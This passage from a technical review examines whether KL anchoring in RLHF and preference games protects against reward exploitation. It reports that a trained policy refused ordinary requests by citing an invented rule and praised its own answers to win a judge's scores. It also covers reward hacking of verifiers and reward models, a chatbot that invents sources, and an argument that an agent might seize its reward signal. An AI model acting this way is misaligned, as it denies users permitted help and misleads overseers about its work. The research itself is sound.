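The algorithm in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* avoids the second drawback. It makes a trial update against the opponent's current policy, then returns to the starting point and makes the real update against the opponent's trial policy. The trial update dampens the circling, so η can be as large as 1/(β+3), which hardly depends on β. The table uses the same rock-heavy reference and the guaranteed rates. Each extragradient step calculates the win rates twice.

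| β | Exploitability at the end point | Steps to cut the divergence tenfold, magnetic mirror descent | Steps to cut the divergence tenfold, extragradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 59 | 70 |
| 0.01 | 0.0023 | 5,800 | 690 |
| 0.001 | 0.00023 | 576,000 | 6,900 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and Sokota and colleagues found that steps larger than the theory allows worked faster in their test games. But the trade-off matters when each step requires new comparisons from human annotators.

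Noise adds to the drawbacks of a small β. If the estimated win rates contain random errors of typical size σ, the guarantee for the extragradient method allows a lasting divergence of up to 4σ²·log(3|Y|)/β, where |Y| is the number of possible responses. With three responses and typical errors of five percentage points, this bound is 0.22 nats at β = 0.1 and 2.2 nats at β = 0.01. A developer with noisy data may therefore end up closer to the Nash equilibrium by accepting some displacement.

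### Lowering β during training

The most direct way to remove the displacement is to start with a strong penalty and weaken it. Sokota and colleagues tried this on payoff matrices taken from Diplomacy positions, setting β to 1/(5√t) at step t. They compared it with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the standard method for solving poker-like games, which guarantees only that the average policy converges. CFR was usually ahead early on, but magnetic mirror descent tended to catch up in longer runs. In small card and board games, magnetic mirror descent with the weakening penalty did about as well as CFR or better, but CFR+, an improved version of CFR, did best.

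Lowering β while keeping the reference fixed moves the policy towards the Nash equilibrium nearest to that reference, provided training keeps up with the change in β. The step size generally has to fall along with β, so progress slows as the policy gets closer.

### Replacing the reference

Another way to remove the displacement is to keep β fixed, solve the penalized game, make the solution the new reference, and repeat. This works in a zero-sum game because the inequality that identified the nearest Nash equilibrium also implies that each solution is closer to every Nash equilibrium than the old reference was, by at least the divergence between the solution and that reference. The sequence can stop only when the solution equals its reference. The penalty then doesn't displace the policy, so the policy is a Nash equilibrium.

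In rock-paper-scissors with β = 0.1, the original reference has an exploitability of 0.125. The first three solutions lower it to 0.033, 0.015 and 0.003. With the original reference fixed, β would have to be about 0.01 to reach a similarly low exploitability, and each solution would take far more steps.

Wang and colleagues apply this to language models. They prove that each replacement strictly reduces the divergence from the nearest Nash equilibrium of the original preference game, unless the policy has already reached one. They conclude that the sequence converges to a Nash equilibrium, and they extend the analysis to rounds that training solves only approximately. *NashPG* proves a similar result for two-player zero-sum games with successive moves and hidden information.

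Repeatedly replacing the reference can lead to a different Nash equilibrium than lowering β does. In the earlier example, answers A and B tie, A beats C 90% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time. As β falls with the reference fixed, the policy's probability of A approaches 75%. With repeated replacement at β = 0.1, it approaches 78%, because A gains on B in every round where C still has some probability, and the next reference keeps that gain.

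Regularized Nash dynamics, which Julien Perolat and co-authors introduced in 2021, puts the penalty into the reward. Whenever a player acts, the algorithm subtracts β·log(π/π_ref) for that action from the player's reward and adds the same amount to the opponent's, so the game remains zero-sum. On average, the subtraction equals the KL penalty. The players learn until they are near the equilibrium of this modified game, and their policy then becomes the new reference. DeepNash, the neural-network version in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reached the top three on Gravon, an online platform for Stratego. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it also won nearly every match against existing programs.

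### Letting the reference trail

The reference can also follow the policy continuously, which avoids having to decide when a round is finished, but it must lag behind. If the reference were always the current policy, the two penalties in magnetic mirror descent would merge into (β + 1/η)·KL(π‖π_t). That is the unpenalized learning rule with a smaller step size, under which the policy circles instead of converging. Sokota and colleagues tested a trailing reference with constant β and η in the same small card and board games. The current policy again converged, and did about as well as CFR or better.

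*NashPG* and Wang and colleagues prove convergence when training solves each round before replacing the reference. Their proofs do not cover a reference that moves continuously or a schedule for lowering β. Holeček and Lisý (2026) are therefore too broad when they write in *NashDreamer* that they know of no convergence results for magnetic mirror descent when the reference changes or the penalty weakens.

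The existing proofs are also limited. The one in *NashPG* gives no rate of convergence and assumes the game has a Nash equilibrium in which every strategy has positive probability. Some games, such as 3×3 Dark Hex, have no such equilibrium. In this board game, players can't see each other's pieces and the first player can force a win, so an equilibrium policy for that player never uses a strategy that can lose. *NashPG* claims no guarantee for the practical algorithm, which trains a neural network with policy gradients, and notes that the guarantee for regularized Nash dynamics does not carry over to neural networks.

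### Exploitability in larger games

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, measured exact exploitability in five games with hidden information, each with millions of distinct situations for the players. They tried 50 settings of each of seven algorithms in each game and retrained the best five from new random starts, totaling 7,000 runs. The three ordinary policy-gradient methods with a constant penalty, including magnetic mirror descent, did best and performed about equally well. Regularized Nash dynamics, the one algorithm designed to remove the displacement, sometimes matched them but was usually easier to exploit.

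The penalty strength had a large effect on exploitability, which was lowest on average across the policy-gradient methods with entropy penalties between 0.05 and 0.2. Popular software libraries default to values between 0 and 0.01, which may be why earlier studies found these methods weak. In these games, a penalty strong enough to noticeably displace the equilibrium gave better results than a weak one, at least within the 10 million steps of each run.

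The resulting policies were still far from Nash. Those trained with magnetic mirror descent had an exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, a version with hidden moves, and 0.20 in a variant of Dark Hex. A win counts 1 and a loss −1, so a best-responding opponent would win about 57% and 60% of games, counting draws as half. A version of CFR that works through the whole game reached 0.0004 and 0.001. We can't tell how much of the difference is due to displacement, because Rudolph and colleagues saw signs that all the algorithms would have kept improving with more training.

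*NashPG* suggests that regularized Nash dynamics did poorly because of its less developed update rule, not because it replaces the reference. The paper's algorithm also replaces the reference but uses standard policy gradients, and its exploitability in small benchmark games was comparable to or lower than that of earlier methods.

Holeček and Lisý's results also depend on the game. They compared magnetic mirror descent, with a fixed uniform reference, to regularized Nash dynamics in Battleship and 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game. They also ran both algorithms inside NashDreamer, which learns a simulator of the game from real play and trains the policy in it. The table shows how much trained opponents could gain against each policy, summed over both sides, so a Nash equilibrium would score zero. The margins are two standard deviations.

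| Algorithm | Goofspiel, 10,000 batches | Goofspiel, 30,000 batches | Battleship, 10,000 batches | Battleship, 30,000 batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.83 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 1.31 | 1.02 ± 0.15 |
| Regularized Nash dynamics | 0.74 | 0.36 ± 0.29 | 1.42 | 1.16 ± 0.18 |
| Magnetic mirror descent in NashDreamer | 0.85 | 0.76 ± 0.08 | 1.21 | 0.82 ± 0.16 |
| Regularized Nash dynamics in NashDreamer | 0.47 | 0.17 ± 0.14 | 1.20 | 1.17 ± 0.26 |

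In Goofspiel, magnetic mirror descent improved by only 0.01 in the last 10,000 batches, while regularized Nash dynamics kept improving. We would expect this if the fixed reference were holding the policy away from the Nash equilibrium. But Holeček and Lisý used the same settings for magnetic mirror descent in every game, so a poor choice of β or η could have had the same effect. In Battleship, magnetic mirror descent was still improving and finished slightly ahead, so displacement was probably not the main obstacle there. The figures are lower bounds, because a better opponent might have gained more.

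### Stratego

The strongest result so far comes from Ataraxos, a program that lowers β. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents the program, which was built for Stratego, a two-player game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history. It also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

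For choosing moves, the reference picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for that piece. Training begins with a strong penalty and large updates, and both shrink on fixed schedules. When the penalty shrank too slowly, the program's play remained underdeveloped. Shrinking it too fast brought quick improvement at first, but the program's play lost its randomness. The program then had little capacity to learn more and was often easy to exploit.

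Training Ataraxos took a week on 16 graphics processors and used roughly 1/500 of the computation and 1/30 of the games that DeepNash needed. This doesn't show that lowering β is better than replacing the reference, because Ataraxos also had a much faster simulator, a different network and a search procedure that DeepNash lacked. Before each move, the search applies one more step of magnetic mirror descent to the current position.

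Results against people are also weak evidence of the distance from Nash, and nobody can calculate exploitability in a game as large as Stratego. The match was a partial test of exploitability, since Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes another recent program, which beat the two strongest human players of an online strategy game 189–67 and 32–18. The program played better with its network's parameters averaged over training, giving recent values more weight. This requires storing only one extra network, but the guarantees for averaging policies don't apply to averaging parameters.

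### When the exact equilibrium is worth reaching

In Stratego, the rules determine who has won, so a policy closer to the Nash equilibrium is harder to beat at the game people actually play. A preference game instead takes its payoffs from people's judgements or from a model of those judgements. Wang and colleagues object that the regularized equilibrium fails to reflect true human preferences, but the equilibrium without the penalty reflects them only if the preference model is accurate. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* avoids this problem by assuming that the algorithm can query the true preferences through annotators.

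In the earlier example of a chatbot that can add sources to its answers, β = 0.1 kept the share of answers with sources at 7%. If the developers replace the reference with the newly trained policy after each round, the share rises to 36%, then 80%, then 97%. Users would prefer the final policy to the original reference 69% of the time if the preference model is right about sources, and 31% of the time if the chatbot invents them.

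## In theory, when does anchoring protect against reward exploitation?

If the chatbot invents its sources, the anchor at β = 0.1 protects users because the reference model rarely adds sources. More generally, a learned reward is likely to be most accurate on responses like the reference model's, and the penalty discourages the policy from giving much probability to anything else. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes this as the main purpose of the penalty in RLHF.

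The argument that anchoring protects against reward exploitation has three premises: the reference itself rarely exploits the reward, the reward's errors lie mainly in responses that the reference rarely gives, and a policy at a small KL divergence from the reference cannot gain much from those errors.

### When the reference already exploits the reward

Some training rewards come from an automatic check that gives a response 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies checks that accept every correct response but also some wrong ones, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. The paper calls these wrongly accepted responses hacks.

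Suppose 50% of the reference's answers are correct, 1% are hacks, and the check rejects the rest. Correct answers and hacks earn the same reward, so the anchor keeps them in the same ratio as in the reference, with one hack for every 50 correct answers at every β. As β falls to zero, hacks approach 2% of all answers. If the reference instead gave three hacks for every correct answer, the best policy would also give three hacks for every correct answer.

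This protection is modest. Without a penalty, hacks and correct answers earn the same reward, and Moya and colleagues show that training can shift probability from one to the other. An update that makes correct answers more likely may increase the probability of hacks even more, and hacks contribute more to the next update as their share grows. The anchor prevents this drift at the optimum, but it doesn't reduce hacks' share of accepted answers below its level in the reference.

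Moya and colleagues also bound how far the probability of a hack can move during training. If training starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient, the probability changes by at most √(K/2), where K is the policy's divergence from the reference. K is at most the share of the reference's answers that are rejected, divided by β. In the example, where the largest possible reward is 1, guaranteeing a change of no more than five percentage points would take a β of about 98, which is so strong that the policy would barely learn anything.

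No penalty calculated only from the policy, the reference and the check can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct answers. If the accepted answers that are correct were hacks instead, and the accepted hacks were correct, the check would give the same rewards and training would make the same updates. An update that reduces hacks in the original case would therefore reduce correct answers in the swapped one. Moya and colleagues conclude that a guarantee needs outside information, such as people auditing some of the accepted answers.

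Anchoring protects less when the reference model gives a good and a bad response equally often but the proxy reward scores the bad one higher. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that the proxy reward alone then determines their relative odds. With a reward gap of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the policy gives the bad response about 148 times as often as the good one.

### Rare responses with enormous rewards

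Even an error in an extremely rare response can defeat the penalty if the reward is large enough. Suppose a fault in the reward model gives a score of one million to a response that has a probability of 10⁻¹² under the reference, while ordinary responses score around zero. Moving a probability of 0.001 onto that response adds 1,000 to the average reward. The divergence is

0.001 · ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) ≈ 0.02 nats

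At β = 1, the policy gains 1,000 in proxy reward and incurs a penalty of only 0.02. It still answers like the reference 999 times in 1,000, so its true reward hardly changes.

With only one such response, a large enough β would remove the incentive. Kwa and colleagues show that no β is large enough if the rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct). The table shows why, with columns giving the divergence in nats for three possible reward distributions under the reference. In each row, the policy moves a probability of 1/t onto responses with rewards above t, which adds about 1 to the average reward.

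| Reward threshold t | Heavy tail (probability 1/t³ above t) | Exponential tail (probability e⁻ᵗ above t) | Standard normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 | 500 |

When the reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, each equal gain in reward requires less divergence as the policy moves further into the tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any target average reward and any divergence limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit. The one-learner formula also no longer applies, because its constant Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference, is infinite for every β. Training therefore has no best policy to settle on.

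The proxy reward is the sum of the true reward, V, and an error, X. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V is light-tailed, its average can't change much when the policy's divergence from the reference model is small. So when X is heavy-tailed, the average proxy reward can grow without limit while the average true reward stays close to its value under the reference model. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

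Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but training may not find them. They think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both keep growing, which might allow real improvement. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, as the first RLHF work on language models did. Making an exploit more extreme adds little divergence, so the policy can raise its reward by giving up quality to free the divergence that the exploit needs.

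### Light-tailed errors

Anchoring protects much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero.

The policy weights each response by exp((V + X)/β), where V is the true reward and X is the error in the proxy reward. This weight is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). If V and X are independent under the reference and both factors have finite averages, V ends up with the same distribution as if training had used the true reward alone. Suppose V is normal with variance 1 and X is normal with variance 4. At β = 0.5, the average true reward rises by 2, as it would without the error, but the average proxy reward rises by 10 and the policy moves 10 nats from the reference instead of 2.

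The anchor doesn't protect anything in this example, because the true reward rises by 1/β and a weaker penalty is therefore always better. The developer's only mistake would be to believe the proxy's figure of 10.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. In their example, V is again normal with variance 1, but the error has a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error still averages zero at every level of quality, but the responses with very high scores are mostly mediocre responses that the reward model overrates. Under the one-learner formula, β = 0.5 raises the true reward by only 0.49, and no β, however small, can raise it above 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments found true reward falling under heavy optimization.

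### Are reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

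Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the chat model but would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. In the worked example above, a divergence of 0.02 nats was enough to raise the average reward by 1,000.

This is reassuring about the most extreme failure, at least for these two small models. But the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a light-tailed score suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes common open reward models as often roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, and the researchers had to make the rewards heavy-tailed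 artificially for one experiment. They also prove that a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which counts large probability ratios more heavily than KL does, keeps the gain finite for a broad class of heavy tails.

Other rewards may behave differently. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, whose profits are naturally heavy-tailed. Its developers could clip the reward to a fixed range, but the agent would then have no incentive to limit losses beyond the bottom of that range.

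### Preferences have a limited range

In a preference game, the payoff is a win rate, which lies between 0 and 1, so moving 0.001 of probability from some responses to others can add at most 0.001 to the payoff. By the same inequality that Moya and colleagues use, a policy K nats from the reference can gain at most √(K/2) in average payoff against a fixed opponent, which is 0.1 for 0.02 nats. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore can't happen in a preference game, or with a reward of 0 or 1.

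The limit on payoffs doesn't help if the preference itself is wrong. The chatbot's invented sources won 70% of comparisons in training, only a moderate payoff, yet at β = 0.02 nearly every answer included them. At that β, the exp(1/β) limit on how far a probability can move is far too loose to prevent this. If the penalty is weak enough, a small, consistent error can do as much harm as a rare, enormous one.

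### When the reference only predicts a trusted agent

The argument for protection also assumes that staying near the reference means staying near behaviour that developers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) object in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the reference is usually a model trained to predict a trusted agent, such as the people who wrote its training text. Good prediction keeps KL(trusted‖reference) small and the penalty keeps KL(policy‖reference) small, but together these put no limit on KL(policy‖trusted).

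For example, suppose people, whose behavior is the trusted policy, never take a certain action, but the reference gives it a probability of 1% because of its uncertainty. KL(trusted‖reference) is only about 0.01 nats, and a policy identical to the reference is zero nats from it. But KL(policy‖trusted) is infinite, because the policy sometimes takes an action that people never take.

Cohen and colleagues then argue that a better predictor wouldn't fix the problem. In a situation without precedent, a careful predictor can't rule out that people would start doing something new, especially something easy to describe. A capable optimizer can exploit that uncertainty. They prove a version of this for Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives each one a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its program in bits.

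The proof starts from any hypothesis about how people act and adds a clause saying that they switch to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward if event E happens. Until E happens, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so no amount of earlier data can distinguish them. If the clause takes Δ bits of code, the new hypothesis keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the old one's weight. Once E happens, an agent can follow the near-optimal policy with a total divergence of roughly Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. For a 50-bit clause, that total is about 35 nats, no matter how many actions the agent takes after E.

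The clause has to describe the reward, the event and a search for a good policy, and all three descriptions may be short. The result doesn't depend on how well the trusted people behaved. More training data helps only by using up the simple events that have not yet happened, and it does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

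A penalty with a fixed β also protects less if the agent incurs it only once while reward accumulates over time. The agent loses about 35β when it switches but gains extra reward at every later step, so if it runs long enough, the extra reward exceeds the penalty at any β.

The theorem assumes Solomonoff induction, which is impossible to compute and which language models approximate roughly at best. It also assumes an agent capable enough to find the near-optimal policy. The result is alarming only if near-maximal reward is a bad outcome, as it might be if the surest way to get it were to seize control of the reward signal. In an experiment with a language model, Cohen and colleagues found an agent exploiting a simple behaviour, silence, that incurred little penalty for departing from the reference, but they say that this supports only parts of the argument. The gap between the reference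 and the people it predicts does not depend on these assumptions and affects any reference trained by prediction.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it, and the leftover probability is the chance that the agent asks a person for help instead. If the true description of the trusted people is among those hypotheses, which the paper shows is very likely with the right settings, the reference never gives an action more probability than the people do. Any limit on the agent's divergence from the reference then also applies to its divergence from the people. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and the agent would sometimes have to stop and wait for help.

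### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Theory supports anchoring more strongly when the errors come from having too little data. In offline learning, the learner has n recorded comparisons and can't collect more. A response that appears in only a few of them may look excellent by luck, and an optimizer will tend to choose it. The usual defence is explicit pessimism, which lowers each estimated payoff to allow for its uncertainty.

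*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) shows that in a two-player zero-sum game, the penalty can protect against reward exploitation without pessimism. The method fits the payoffs by least squares and solves the penalized game as if the fitted payoffs were correct. The paper proves that the amount the two players could still gain by deviating in the true penalized game shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of samples. The earlier guarantee for these games, which relied on pessimism, was 1/√n. Reducing the guaranteed gap tenfold therefore takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times.

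The faster rate comes from the shape of the penalty. Errors in the estimated payoffs typically shrink like 1/√n, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the equilibrium moves by at most 2/β times the largest relevant error. A player who misses the best reply loses β times the divergence from it. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so the loss shrinks like 1/n.

A weak penalty loses most of this benefit. The bound grows like 1/β + 1/β³, so lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the data needed for the same guarantee by nearly a thousand. The data must also cover every way either player could deviate while the other plays the equilibrium, and nobody knows the equilibrium in advance.

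*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) extends the result to games with m players whose interests may partly agree. It replaces the condition on the data with one about deviations from the reference instead of the equilibrium, which a developer can check. The error bound for the regularized Nash equilibrium again shrinks like 1/n, but it includes a factor of exp(m/β), which for two players is about 7 at β = 1 and about 500 million at β = 0.1.

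Finding that equilibrium can also be computationally intractable. Chen and Zhang's practical algorithm instead targets a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate through a shared signal and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. The statistical rate for this equilibrium is the usual 1/√n.

The checkable condition is hard to satisfy for text. The possible deviations include always giving the reference's rarest response, so if the data came from the reference, the constant in the bound is at least one divided by that response's probability. This constant is extremely large for long replies, so the guarantee is weakest for the rare responses where an anchor is supposed to protect against exploitation.

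Both papers also assume that the model could fit the true payoffs and that the errors in the data average out. If the annotators never check the chatbot's sources, their errors won't average out, and more comparisons will only bring the policy closer to an equilibrium full of invented sources. The guarantee of a small gap also applies only to the penalized game, so it doesn't cover how far the penalty moves the equilibrium from the Nash equilibrium of the original game.

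### Planning for wrong preferences

A developer can allow for errors in the estimated preferences directly instead of relying on the anchor. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, keep the KL penalty but add an adversary that can replace the estimated preference probabilities with any others within a distance ρ. The distance is the KL divergence between the new and estimated probabilities, summed over all pairs of responses. The policy maximizes its payoff against the worst combination of opponent and preferences. If the true preferences lie within ρ of the estimate, the policy's worst-case payoff in the penalized game is at least the value the developer calculated.

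This approach is most useful when a policy relies on narrow margins. Ahmed and colleagues built 60 games with three responses each and cyclic preferences. In each game, one response beat another by only 1.5 to 4 percentage points, while the other two margins were 25 to 40 points. With β = 0.05 and a uniform reference, the ordinary equilibrium's worst-case payoff at ρ = 0.2 was about 0.032 below the best achievable, and the robust policy came within 0.0014 of it. But the extra caution made a policy trained for ρ = 0.4 do worse on average than the ordinary one when the preferences could shift by only 0.05 or 0.1.

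Exact robust solutions are hard to compute, so the main algorithm solves a simplified game. In general, its guarantee allows a shortfall of at least ρ/(4β), which at β = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2 equals 1, the whole range of a win rate. An additional assumption removes the ρ/(4β) term. Ahmed and colleagues say that their experiments don't verify the guarantee.

The method did help in a summarization task. Three language models that took no part in training each compared two robust policies with a policy trained by Nash-MD, the method of Munos and colleagues. The robust policies won between 58% and 73% of comparisons in five of the six pairings of judge and robust policy, and 49% in the other. This suggests that they relied less on the quirks of the preference model used in training, though these judges may share errors with that model.

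Covering a larger, systematic error requires a much larger radius. In the chatbot example, users who check the sources favour them 30% of the time instead of 70%, and the radius must be at least 0.34 to include those users. A radius that large also includes users who favour sources 99.7% of the time, so the robust policy has to hedge between nearly opposite preferences.

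## What do training experiments show about protection?

To test whether an anchor protects against reward exploitation, researchers need to measure the true reward, which nobody can observe directly in ordinary training. Most experiments therefore use a larger model in place of human judges. Researchers train a smaller reward model on a limited set of comparisons labeled by the larger model, then train a policy on the smaller model's scores. They can grade the policy with the larger model at any stage to see when the smaller model's scores diverge from the larger model's.

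### The gold-model experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as their "gold" standard to label 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions. They fitted proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to these labels, then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy.

As training went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

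R(d) = d · (a − b·log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_ref)

The reference is the policy before this stage of training, and a and b are constants fitted for each reward model. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and returns to its starting value at e times that d, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. A policy whose gold score peaks at 10 nats would lose all its improvement by the time its KL divergence reached about 74 nats.

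Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike the proxy's training data, where the proxy's scores are less reliable. Simple noise in the proxy can't explain the fall, because the gold score would keep rising if the errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, as in the earlier example. Their explanation supports one premise of the case for anchoring, that the proxy's errors lie mostly in responses the reference model rarely gives.

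These runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty strength, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner and closer to the reference. But policies at the same distance from the reference had the same gold score, whatever the penalty. The effect was "akin to early stopping", in that training without a penalty and stopping at the right moment could have reached the same gold score.

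The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence from the reference, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The one-learner formula predicts the higher proxy score. The penalized optimum has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same divergence, because a policy with more would score better on the objective. The formula doesn't determine whether the extra proxy reward reflects quality or error. In this experiment, the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in the gold score.

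Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. This limit seemed to reduce over-optimization more than the explicit penalty did, and they don't know why.

The same curve appears when training is anchored throughout. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which fit the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model and build the anchor into the loss. When GPT-4's judgements were used as the true reward, the curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The anchored policies still over-optimized when the KL budget was large enough.

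### Later sweeps of the penalty strength

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with newer models. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that gave each answer a score from 0 to 9. They trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to predict these scores without written reasoning, then used it to train Llama-3.1-8B. They compared penalties of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with no penalty. Every policy showed a similar pattern of exploitation when scored by the gold standard.

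The range of penalties may have been narrower than it looks. The experiments used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and divides the differences between their scores by the standard deviation within the group. In points on the judge's scale, the penalty per nat of divergence from the reference model is therefore β times that standard deviation, so it can weaken as the policy learns to satisfy the judge. With a β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 points per nat when a group's scores have a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.01 if the scores later cluster near 9 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

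All experiments of this kind can miss exploitation, because the gold model can also give high scores to answers that exploit it. In another part of the study, Liu and colleagues used judges that reason in writing before scoring, and the policies did very well under the gold standard too. A Llama-3.1-8B policy did so by refusing ordinary requests, citing an invented rule that forbade them, and adding a favourable review of its own answer. It also beat the baseline model about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark graded by a different language model. These runs had no penalty, so we can't tell from them whether an anchor would have helped.

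In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller policy, Pythia 1B, to summarize Reddit posts with penalty coefficients β from 0 to 0.2. They chose 0.01 for its win rate under the gold standard, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a given β set the same trade-off between reward and penalty throughout training.

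Before reinforcement learning, the policy's summaries beat human-written ones 15.7% of the time. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.01, the win rate peaked at 55.8% and then fell to 21.0% by the end of training. The gold reward peaked at around 100 nats from the reference, or almost 2 nats per token, since the summaries were at most 53 tokens long. The penalty for that distance was only one point of reward.

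Stronger penalties kept the policy closer to the reference but made it explore less, which limited how much its summaries could improve. Ono and colleagues conclude that the penalty controls how far the policy moves, but that protection also depends on which directions it moves in.

### Collapse with an accurate reward

Training can also fail when the reward is accurate. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. The training reward kept rising, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, eventually fell. Training and testing used the same standard of correctness, so the model failed to generalize rather than exploiting a faulty score.

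In one experiment, training resumed from the checkpoint with the best test accuracy, which also served as the reference. This setup is unusually favorable to anchoring, because the reference is the best policy found so far. Penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A penalty of 1 prevented it, but the policy then stopped improving. Performance deteriorated quickly when the policy was anchored to the original base model instead.

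Huang and colleagues blame the direction of the divergence. As the example of replies A and B showed, the usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), rises only slightly when a policy drops a response that the reference sometimes gives. The reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), would be infinite if the policy never gave that response. A policy can therefore abandon most of the reference's ways of solving a problem while the usual penalty stays small.

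Their measurements fit this account. After 100 steps of continued training, raising β had sharply reduced KL(π‖π_ref) but affected KL(π_ref‖π) much less. They prevented the decline by putting one correct solution from the reference into each group of sampled answers, so that the policy kept training on methods it might otherwise drop.

The developers of TMax, the recipe for terminal agents, dropped the penalty because of a similar trade-off between milder collapses and a lower reward.

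### Results in the penalty's favour

A penalty can be useful even if it only delays failure. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained models on programming problems without checking whether the programs worked. The reward was the model's own confidence, measured in four ways. Confidence is a poor proxy for correctness once training targets it, because a model can become more confident about wrong answers as well as right ones.

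Without a penalty, all four versions collapsed. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average answer shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. The same model kept its answers at about 5,300 tokens when the reward came from running the programs. One confidence-based version solved 16.6% of the test problems at step 30, slightly more than the 15.4% solved at step 100 after training on real test results, but its gains didn't last.

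Jin and colleagues compared a penalty of 0.005 with no penalty and found that the penalty moderately slowed the collapse. That gives a developer more time to stop while the policy is still improving, but even with the penalty, confidence was not a reward that could sustain long training. The number of answers sampled per problem and the sampling temperature also affected how quickly the collapse happened.

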